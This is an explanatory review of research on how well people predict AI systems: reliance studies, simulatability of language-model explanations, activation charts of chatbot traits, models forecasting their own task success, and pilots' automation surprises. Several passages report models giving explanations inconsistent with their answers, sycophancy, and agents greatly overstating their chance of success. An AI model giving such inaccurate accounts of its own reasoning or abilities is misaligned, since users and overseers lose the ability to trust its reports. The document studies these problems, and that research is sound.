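People may follow a model's answer because they expect it to be right, because they have no opinion of their own, or because checking would take too long. If two people both give a model a 70% chance of being right, the one who can check its answers more easily will rely on it less. A researcher who recorded only their choices would wrongly conclude that they disagreed about how likely the model was to be right.

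In most reliance experiments, people see the model's answer before they decide whether to accept it, so they are judging an answer instead of predicting one. A purchasing manager deciding whether to give her AI assistant a contract has no answer to judge yet. Someone who is good at catching bad answers could still be poor at predicting which tasks will produce them.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that was right 75% of the time, different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When people overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to be rejecting correct advice as wrong advice. This is partly because there was three times as much correct advice, so someone who overruled the AI at random would reject correct advice three times as often as wrong advice.

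In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that when people got little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it matched their own answers on cases where they felt confident. People may be especially tempted to judge a model this way on an unfamiliar kind of case, where they have few results to go on. This would be risky, because a model can agree with them on everything they find obvious and still fail on the cases where they need help. Past scores can also mislead people when a model is used on a different kind of data from the data set its accuracy was measured on, as He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*.

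### Telling people that a case is unusual

If people fail only because they don't notice unusual cases, warning them should solve most of the problem. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, tested this by having people adjust an AI system's numerical predictions.

Suppose a system's predictions are 10 units too low on ordinary cases and 50 units too low on outliers, or out-of-distribution cases. Someone who sees only outliers can learn to add about 50. Someone who sees both kinds should add 10 on ordinary cases and 50 on outliers. If she adds 30 to every prediction instead, her answers will be 20 units too high on ordinary cases and 20 too low on outliers.

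Participants who saw a mixture of ordinary cases and outliers corrected the system by amounts that were too similar for the two kinds. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than the answers of people who saw only one kind of case. People seem able to learn how far to correct a system on a single kind of case, even an unusual one, but have trouble using a different correction for each of two kinds.

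In another experiment, a warning shown with outliers reduced the distance from the best answers by 35% on average. A message confirming that a case was ordinary reduced it by 28%, and both together reduced it by 49%. If these reductions applied to the errors in the earlier experiment, people who saw both messages would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best answers than people who saw only one kind of case. The messages also worked on cases just outside the range of the training data, which matters because real cases are often hard to classify as ordinary or strange.

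Warnings about a system's confidence have had mixed results. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study in which people were told whether a health model was working on unfamiliar data. They trusted predictions with low confidence scores less and were less willing to base medical decisions on them. But Suresh, Lao and Liccardi found in *Misplaced Trust* (2020) that people trusted a system's wrong recommendations even when they were told its confidence was low. These findings are compatible, since a low score can reduce trust on average even if many people notice the warning, don't know what to do about it, and so follow the wrong answer.

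Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues had to notice any change in the cases for themselves. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) examined how people rely on a model when they know that the data have changed. They studied covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between an input and its correct answer does not. For example, a court might start to see many more young defendants, while defendants with the same record and age behave as they did before. People who know about such a shift are spared most of the difficulty of noticing it, but they must still work out what the model will do with the new cases and whether to follow it.

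### From prices to open-ended answers

Researchers do not appear to have repeated these comparisons of ordinary and out-of-distribution cases with language models. The closest experiments vary the answer rather than the kind of case. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Participants judged answers they had already seen, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could have predicted those answers.

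One obstacle is that outsiders rarely know what a language model's training data contain. Liu and colleagues could exclude everyone under 25 from training and be certain that young defendants were new to their model. An experimenter who gives a commercial chatbot an odd contract can make the task new to the participants, but can't be sure that it is out of distribution for the chatbot.

Unusual cases are also harder to notice in a long document. Each apartment had eight listed features, two of which made the layout strange. But a contract has no such list, and a clause that looks routine to a purchasing manager may be rare in the model's training data.

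Open-ended outputs make prediction harder to score. When a model estimates a price, a researcher can subtract the participant's guess from the model's answer. But an assistant reviewing a contract might misread a clause, leave it out, or describe it correctly and recommend the wrong response. Someone who expected a mistake about liability would be partly right if the assistant never mentioned liability. Researchers could ask narrower questions, such as whether the review will mention the renewal date or recommend signing, but they would then measure only how well people predict those parts of the review.

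The direction of people's errors depends on the model, as it did in the school mathematics forecasts. A current language model would very probably adjust for the strange layout of three bathrooms and one bedroom, so people who expected it to do so would be right.

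## Whether explanations help people predict unseen outputs

A purchasing manager can ask her AI assistant to explain what it did with one contract and use the answer to predict what it will do with the next. Suppose it flags a termination clause as risky and explains that the supplier could leave on 30 days' notice. She will probably infer that it wouldn't flag the same clause if it required a year's notice. If the assistant does respond to the length of the notice, the explanation has helped her predict how it will treat contracts she hasn't shown it yet.

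Simulatability is how accurately an observer can predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested two forms of it. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. The manager's guess about a year's notice is a counterfactual simulation. If she read the assistant's verdicts on ten clauses and then predicted its verdict on an eleventh, that would be forward simulation.

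High accuracy doesn't show that an explanation helped, because she might have predicted just as well without it. Researchers therefore measure accuracy twice:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the manager predicts the assistant's verdicts on 20 altered clauses and gets 12 right, or 60%. She then reads its explanations and changes five predictions, four from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. She now has 15 right, or 75%, a gain of 15 percentage points. A gain of zero could mean that the explanations changed none of her predictions, or that they misled her as often as they helped.

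Hase and Bansal took several precautions that earlier studies had skipped. They tested people on different cases from the ones explained to them, since an explanation often reveals the output. They also used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so someone who always predicted that the model would give the true answer would score 50%.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted whether one model would classify a movie review as positive or negative, or whether another model would label a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. They studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted again. Before seeing the explanations, they were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes.

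Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. Listing the features that most influenced a decision raised students' accuracy in predicting the model's outputs on income data by 11 points. Comparing each case with a similar known one raised their accuracy on counterfactual questions by almost 10 points. These were the only 2 of 20 comparisons that were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance if no explanation worked. No group studied the examples twice without explanations, so extra study could also account for some of the improvement. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them with counterfactual questions.

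More explanation isn't always better, either, as the eight-feature formula showed in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

### Explanations that sound right

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, but they may not behave as those explanations imply. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its answer is correct, but its explanation led the reader to mispredict that answer.

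In one real case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. It then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues measured two properties of an explanation. Precision is the share of follow-up questions that the model answers as the explanation implies. If an explanation implies answers to ten questions and the model gives eight of them, precision is 80%. Generality is the variety of the questions the explanation covers, calculated as one minus their average similarity. "Humans do not eat meat" would cover more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork."

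Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. But they didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Participants also had to rely on the explanation wherever it was relevant and set aside any question it didn't settle, whereas an ordinary user would guess at those questions.

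Chen and colleagues found no correlation between an explanation's precision and its plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent people judged it to be. Training a model to give explanations people like may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

### Summaries and medical advice

Open-ended answers need a different measure, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into pieces of information and measures precision as the share that reappear in the model's next output. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event, its summary of another article should also include that article's key event. In medicine, an explanation might link a patient's symptoms to three recommendations. If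 the model gives two of those recommendations to another patient with all the same symptoms, precision is 67%.

Average precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries, depending on how the researchers asked for the explanation, and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The news explanations also applied to more varied cases. Limpijankit and colleagues describe summarizing as a skill that a model can apply similarly to any article, while medical advice depends on what the model knows about particular symptoms. They suggest that this kind of test may suit tasks that rely on skill better than tasks that rely on knowledge.

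This doesn't show that explanations help people more with skills. Someone who had never read an explanation would still expect a news summary to mention the key event, so precision could be high even if the explanations didn't help. The medical scores are also less certain, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the news ones. However, precision reached 100% when the researchers gave the model its own explanation to follow, which suggests that the model really was departing from its medical explanations.

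### Much more confidence, little more accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much GPT-4's explanations improved 28 volunteers' predictions of its answers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, attributed to a "robot", and predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Hong and Roth wrote some follow-ups by making a specific kind of change to the original question, and had language models write others freely.

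| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

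After participants saw explanations, their accuracy rose by 2 points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. People may feel more confident the second time they consider a question, so the explanations may not account for all of that increase. Even so, participants ended up highly confident, although more than a third of their predictions were wrong.

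The volunteers predicted well when an explanation stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned programs that give eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer's notes show that they used this to correctly predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch.

People had more trouble when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. One volunteer had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" and didn't know what GPT-4 would conclude once the conditions changed. People did worse than chance on questions that reversed an assumption, with or without an explanation. An explanation could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police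 work dangerous.

These follow-ups were all similar to a question the volunteer had just seen GPT-4 answer, whereas the manager who moves from email to contracts faces a much bigger change of task. None of these experiments tested whether explanations from one kind of task help people predict AI behavior on another, and the poor results on reversed assumptions give little reason to expect that they would.

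### When a language model replaces the person

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers test whether explanations help a language model predict outputs instead. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, but only 2 for people, so testing only language models would have greatly overstated the benefit to people. On the questions that people also answered, the language model and the human volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

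Some of the models' gain may come from guessing more often. Their instructions let them decide whether they had enough information to infer an answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. If an unanswered question counts as a miss, an explanation that only makes a model more likely to answer will raise the model's score.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, identified two other ways such tests can go wrong. They asked language models to predict how another model would classify texts, for example by topic, emotion or the profession of the person described. The predicting model can often do this by classifying the text itself, without using the explanation.

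Poché and colleagues balanced the test so that the classifier was right on half the texts and wrong on the other half. An observer that always gave the true answer would therefore score 50%. But language models given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's work, scored above 70% on several sets of texts. Scoring 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7), so the models must have been inclined to make some of the same mistakes.

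Replacing category names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0" stops an observer from answering directly, but it also means an explanation can succeed just by revealing what Class 0 means. The researchers wrote explanations that did nothing else, and these scored higher than all the real explanations of the same type. A person could take the same shortcuts but would probably share fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

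A second study by Hong and Roth, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), shows how much of an apparent gain can come from information about the task rather than about the model. A language model predicted how three other models would answer questions about short passages. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning on one question made the predictor 18 to 24 points more accurate on another question about the same passage. Short justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4.5 points.

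Hong and Roth then swapped the reasoning between models. Reasoning from Meta's Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24 points when the observer was predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama. One piece of reasoning, for instance, was that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That would help anyone predict that a competent model would decline to say when the Eastern one was founded.

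Such information still helps a person make predictions. But she learns little from it about how this system differs from others, which she would need to know to predict its unusual mistakes.

### Helping weak observers and misleading strong ones

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system search models' responses for unusual behavior, then edit the prompt and sample new responses to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a programming function that picks random numbers, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

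The researchers used these experiments to build a test of counterfactual simulation, in which an observer reads a conversation and judges whether a particular edit would change the model's behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less.

They also used reports from earlier investigations to train two Qwen models, one small and one large, to explain their own behavior. Five other language models then took the test with and without these explanations. Before training, the Qwen models' explanations didn't help any of the five. After training, they helped the weakest models but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained Qwen models named specific causes with great confidence and were often wrong. Believing them hurt strong models more because those models could already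 predict fairly well from the conversation alone.

If people respond in the same way, a confident explanation could help users most on tasks they have never watched the system do, and make their predictions worse on routine tasks they already predict well. Nobody has tested this with people. The volunteer who changed her mind about police work shows that a person can give up a correct prediction, but her case doesn't show whether people who know a system well do so more often.

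### Predicting a chatbot's personality

Someone who designs a chatbot has to predict its behavior from its system prompt, the instructions it receives before any conversation. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty.

Karny and colleagues compared the predictions with scores computed from the model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it processes text. To find the pattern for empathy, they took the average activations for empathetic responses and subtracted the average for unempathetic ones. They then measured how much of this pattern appeared when the model processed a participant's system prompt.

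The participants' predictions differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analyzed. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Their largest error was on a neutral trait, seriousness, which they greatly underestimated. They still had some idea of how prompts differ, since people who predicted more empathy tended to have chatbots with higher empathy scores.

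The rating scale probably exaggerated these errors. Participants had to rate each pair of opposite traits on a single scale from 0 to 10, which left only five steps in each direction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look more extreme. The sycophancy score also only moderately matched how sycophantic the researchers had instructed the model to be in their test prompts.

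About half the participants saw a chart of the scores before they talked to their chatbot. They later reported more trust in it than the other participants did (5.6 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale), but no greater ability to predict unintended behavior. They had predicted the traits before seeing the chart, so the experiment couldn't test whether seeing it would improve those predictions. One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot didn't prioritize it, and then received false information.

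### What people learn by chatting

A larger experiment tested whether people judge a chatbot more accurately after talking to it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people read a system prompt, rated the chatbot on six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. Each person did this twice, once with a helpful assistant and once with a chatbot that would play any character.

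The researchers again scored traits from activations. If **v** is the pattern for a trait and **a** is the model's activations just before it replies, the score is

(**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

In a simplified example with two numbers instead of thousands, a pattern of (3, 4) and activations of (1.5, 2) give a score of (4.5 + 8)/25, or 0.5. This means the activations contain the pattern at half its full strength. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 to compare them with people's ratings.

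In the first session, nobody saw these scores. After a ten-minute chat, participants' average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Their second ratings were also worse than their first when the researchers compared them with the chatbot's average or final scores instead of its initial ones.

In the second session, one group again saw no scores, another saw a chart based on the system prompt, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. The two groups with charts made errors about a third of a standard deviation smaller than the group without one. The changing chart also helped people judge the chatbot's average behavior more than the fixed one did. Only people without a chart became more confident during the study in their ability to predict the chatbot.

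But the chart showed the same scores the researchers used to grade the answers. The improvement was largest for ratings made before the chat, when participants could read the correct answers off the chart. Karny and colleagues argue that copying can't explain the better ratings after the chat, because people then had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation. Participants couldn't have copied those ratings from a single chart, but they could still have estimated the average by watching the chart change, without learning anything from the chatbot's replies.

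It is also unclear whether people who disagreed with the scores were wrong about the chatbot. One participant ignored the chart, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating. The replies read as supportive, but the chatbot's average empathy score was −0.38, so the researchers treat the rating as a large error. They had checked that the scores matched the level of a trait that a system prompt asked for, which is different from checking that they matched what readers saw in the replies. A participant's own reading might have been a good way to predict how kind the next reply would sound.

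No participant had to predict a particular reply. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing that when they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading other models' activations and asked it to predict the effects of edits to prompts. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than when it read only the conversation. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior it caused, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A user who sees a sycophancy score rise could have the same problem, because the score alone doesn't show which change to her request would lower it.

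### Can the system forecast its own success?

A user could also ask the system how likely it is to be right. A language model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer, can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its explanations often fail to convey that confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared this confidence with people's belief that an answer was correct. People who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence brought people's beliefs closer to it and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

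Those participants were judging answers they could already see. Before handing over a long task, a user needs to predict whether the system will complete it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models attempted 100 difficult software tasks, and separate copies of each model estimated its chance of success. One copy made its estimate before the attempt, after reading the task and the existing code, and another made its estimate afterward, when it could also read the proposed solution.

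The last two columns of the table show how well the estimates separated successes from failures. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Separation before the work | Separation after the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
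| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before the work, so reading the solutions made it less overconfident. But a forecaster who always gave 77% for a system that succeeds 22% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

All three models were slightly better at separating successes from failures before they saw a solution than after. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution may distract a model from how hard the task is. In one case, one copy of a model estimated a 45% chance of success because the task depended on a technical detail that would be hard to find. A second copy estimated 82% after seeing a solution that looked sensible but did not work.

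Estimates made during the work were no better at predicting failure. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about as much on tasks they completed as on tasks they failed. A user who stopped the work whenever confidence dropped would have ended many tasks that the models would have completed.

The researchers then told the copies to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for successes and failures, so the instruction made it more cautious without helping it identify the failures. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failures than for successes, although the difference could be due to chance.

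Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change the models' own behavior. The training worked well, but a different model trained on the same records predicted just as accurately, so the study found no sign that models know things about themselves that an outsider can't. The models seem to have learned from the records of past behavior, which an outside observer could study too.

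The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are no longer the best available, and their successors may be less overconfident. A user who has seen enough results can also correct estimates that are consistently too high. The researchers did this statistically for the estimates GPT made after doing the work, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to 1. The correction required knowing how similar tasks had turned out, and it couldn't help GPT tell which solutions would fail. The manager could make a rough version of this correction from memory on a routine task, but not when she gives the assistant its first contract, because she has no earlier results to use.

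## Automation surprise among trained operators

Airline pilots still experience automation surprises, events in which an automated system acts, or fails to act, against its operator's expectation. They work with one system for years, have manuals that describe it, and are trained and tested on it by their employers, advantages that a purchasing manager lacks when she gives an AI assistant its first contract. That pilots are still surprised suggests that experience and instruction are not enough to make people good at predicting a machine. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list questions that pilots ask when this happens, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

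### How a surprise arises

Most modern airliners have a flight management system, a computer that can steer the aircraft along a route and control its speed and altitude. Pilots can type in a whole route or dial a single heading, speed or altitude into a panel. The system works in modes, settings that determine what it controls and what target it follows. One mode holds a rate of climb the pilot has chosen, while another climbs to a chosen altitude at whatever rate keeps the airspeed right. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways of changing altitude alone. Abbreviations on a display show which modes are active.

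An aircraft's automation sometimes changes modes without a command from the pilot. It switches to a mode for leveling off when the aircraft nears a target altitude, and it also switches when the pilot's settings would make the flight unsafe. For instance, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb and the airspeed drops too far, the system leaves the mode that holds the rate of climb, and the aircraft may suddenly climb at a very different rate. Sarter and Woods surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots about surprises, and the 135 who replied gave 28 reports of uncommanded changes, most often of this kind.

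Woods and Sarter think surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's movement rather than the display, for example when they fly straight through the altitude where they expected to level off. By then they may have little time to recover.

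In one of the reports that Sarter and Woods collected, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They leveled off without changing the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed it would start down, it stayed level. Its airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots by the time the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Nothing had broken, but the crew's expectation of when the aircraft would descend had been wrong since they leveled off, and its behavior did not contradict that expectation until the descent was due.

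### A new altitude at the wrong moment

Suppose a controller clears a flight to climb to 10,000 feet, and the pilot dials in 10,000. As the aircraft climbs through 9,500 feet, the autopilot switches to altitude capture, the mode that levels the aircraft off, and an abbreviation starts flashing on the display. Just then the controller changes the clearance to 9,000 feet, which the aircraft has already passed. The pilot dials in 9,000 and expects the aircraft to descend, but it keeps climbing and does not level off at either altitude.

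The example, apart from its figures, comes from Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe's *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, for which airline pilots tried to explain several such events. In this case, the autopilot had already switched to altitude capture and no longer responded to new inputs, though the same turn of the knob would have worked a minute earlier.

A pilot flying by hand can push the nose down whenever she likes, so that experience doesn't prepare her for capture mode, in which the aircraft can't be given a new altitude. She also can't memorize the height at which capture begins, because it varies with the aircraft's speed and other conditions, and the cockpit doesn't always display it.

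A pilot who has learned from the first aircraft that a late change of altitude has no effect would be wrong about another aircraft, on which it can start a descent. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to a crash at Bangalore, India, in 1990. The aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one. This activated a mode called "open descent," in which the engines go to idle and any altitude limits the crew has programmed no longer apply. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to its earlier target, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or to look for one on the display. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

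### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots know such a system by having 20 of them fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. During quiet parts of the flight, the researchers asked questions, such as which modes the pilot expected to see next on the display.

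Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with seven other tasks and questions, including these:

| Task or question | Pilots with a full answer |
| --- | --- |
| Stop a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 of 20 |
| Predict both main mode indications during takeoff | 5 of 20 |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
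| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode near the runway | 3 of 20 |

Another mode change makes stopping the takeoff harder than it looks. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the levers forward to takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting the automatic throttles will see the levers advance again. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen pilots described the usual procedure of pulling back the levers, reversing the engines and braking, but left out the disconnection. Three of them realized their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. These three had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, meaning they knew the fact but had not applied it.

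These results come close to the comparison that most research lacks, since the same pilots used the same system in routine and unusual situations. But the routine tasks required pilots to operate the system, while many of the others required them to recall a fact about it or predict its next mode. Sarter and Woods also built the unusual situations around difficulties that other pilots had reported, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen unfamiliar situations.

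One of the hardest things for pilots to predict was the sequence of mode indications for takeoff, which appears whenever a pilot takes off with the automatic throttles on. The experienced pilots had probably seen it hundreds of times, but only one pilot in the study could predict the whole sequence. Seeing a system work many times evidently doesn't teach people everything it does, perhaps because a normal takeoff goes well whether or not the pilot knows which indication comes next.

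During the final descent in the simulation, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and several indications disappeared from the display. Some pilots who were looking directly at that display took several minutes to notice. This gives some reason to doubt that pilots who can't recite the right indications would still recognize a wrong one.

### What flying experience taught

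Experience helped with some tasks. All six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots failed to say what happens when a pilot sets too steep a climb. Five trainees forgot to switch on a mode after entering a new target, nine times in total, while two experienced pilots forgot once each.

Experienced pilots had also learned which mode suits which situation. When they had to join a set course at low altitude, 93% of them chose a quick method using the panel, while five of the six trainees chose the slower method of typing into the computer. Sarter and Woods distinguish between understanding how the system works and knowing how to operate it. Daily flying seems to teach pilots to operate the system much better than it teaches them how it works.

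Pilots may also be unaware of gaps in their understanding of the automation. After the simulation, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." According to Woods and Sarter, pilots and airlines often cope with confusing automation by avoiding parts of it. A pilot who uses only the modes she can predict will rarely be wrong about what the aircraft does next, but she will learn little from this about the modes she avoids.

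In an earlier survey that Sarter and Woods cite, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Only about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. The simulator results suggest the true share was higher, but the surveyed pilots flew a different aircraft, so the comparison is only a rough indication of overconfidence.

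### Explaining a surprise after it happens

Mauro and colleagues gave questionnaires to 202 airline pilots and could use 178 of the replies. All the pilots tried to explain why an aircraft had not turned as ordered immediately after takeoff. Half also explained two more events, and the other half explained two different ones. They could offer as many explanations as they liked. The researchers accepted any explanation that gave an accurate cause, even if it didn't describe how that cause led to the aircraft's behavior.

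| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | Pilots with no acceptable explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam that leads to the runway | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| The autopilot doesn't respond to a new altitude during altitude capture | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| The aircraft doesn't turn immediately after takeoff | 48.3% | 32.0% |
| The aircraft doesn't join the approach to a new runway | 29.2% | 58.4% |
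| The aircraft misses the required altitudes on a programmed descent | 21.3% | 60.7% |

(The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures match the numbers of pilots in the results table, not the percentages.)

Pilots did best when the autopilot faced the same problem as a person flying by hand. For example, either one will overshoot the radio beam after approaching it too fast and at too sharp an angle, unless they turn early or bank more steeply than usual. About half of the pilots could explain the next two events, which depend on rules that don't apply to manual flying. In one, the autopilot wouldn't turn until the aircraft reached a certain height, although a human pilot can turn as soon as the aircraft is airborne.

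The last two events depend on data and calculations inside the flight computer. When a pilot enters a new runway in the computer, it may leave a gap between the old route and the new approach, and the aircraft then continues on its last heading. If the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, there is no gap and the aircraft turns as expected. Pilots therefore see the same action work on some occasions and not on others.

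This pattern resembles human projection. Knowing how a person would do the task was a good basis for predicting the overshoot but did not help predict the missing turn. Chatbot users rely on similar knowledge when they rank problems by how hard they are for people, though pilots have also been formally taught how the machine differs from a human pilot.

More experienced pilots did not explain the events significantly better, whether experience was measured by flying hours, which ranged from 205 to 20,500, or by years of flying, rank or time in automated aircraft. Captains had flown automated aircraft for an average of about 9,400 hours, compared with about 2,100 for first officers. They rated the flight management system as more predictable and easier to understand than first officers did, but they did not explain its behavior better. Across the whole sample, however, pilots who found the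 system more predictable tended to give better explanations.

Airlines rely on experience to complete pilots' training, so it matters that experience showed no benefit. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. The simulator study suggests that pilots do learn what daily flying requires, but overshoots and failed runway changes may be so rare, or so easy to fix by switching to manual control, that pilots don't learn why they happen.

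The pilots in this study already knew what the aircraft had done when they explained each event, which was probably easier than predicting it. But a pilot who can't explain the failed runway change might still predict it if she remembers that late changes often cause trouble. The scores may understate what pilots knew about their own aircraft, because some of the events may not occur on the type they flew, and the researchers counted blank answers as wrong. With only five events, differences other than the complexity of the automation could have affected the results.

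### Complacency or a wrong idea of the system

Researchers disagree about why operators' expectations fail. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the problem mainly to the individual, who comes to trust a reliable system too much, stops paying close attention and misses the signs that something has changed. Rankin, Woltjer and Field describe a crew trying to make sense of a complicated situation, which interprets each new sign according to what it already believes until the mismatch becomes too large to explain away.

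The second account comes from a tradition that treats thinking as distributed between people and their equipment. In this view, a surprise is a breakdown in coordination between the crew and the machine, and an unclear display can contribute to it as much as an inattentive pilot. If complacency causes the surprises, operators need to become more vigilant, but if the crew's poor understanding causes them, designers should make the system clearer and training should include situations with ambiguous or conflicting information.

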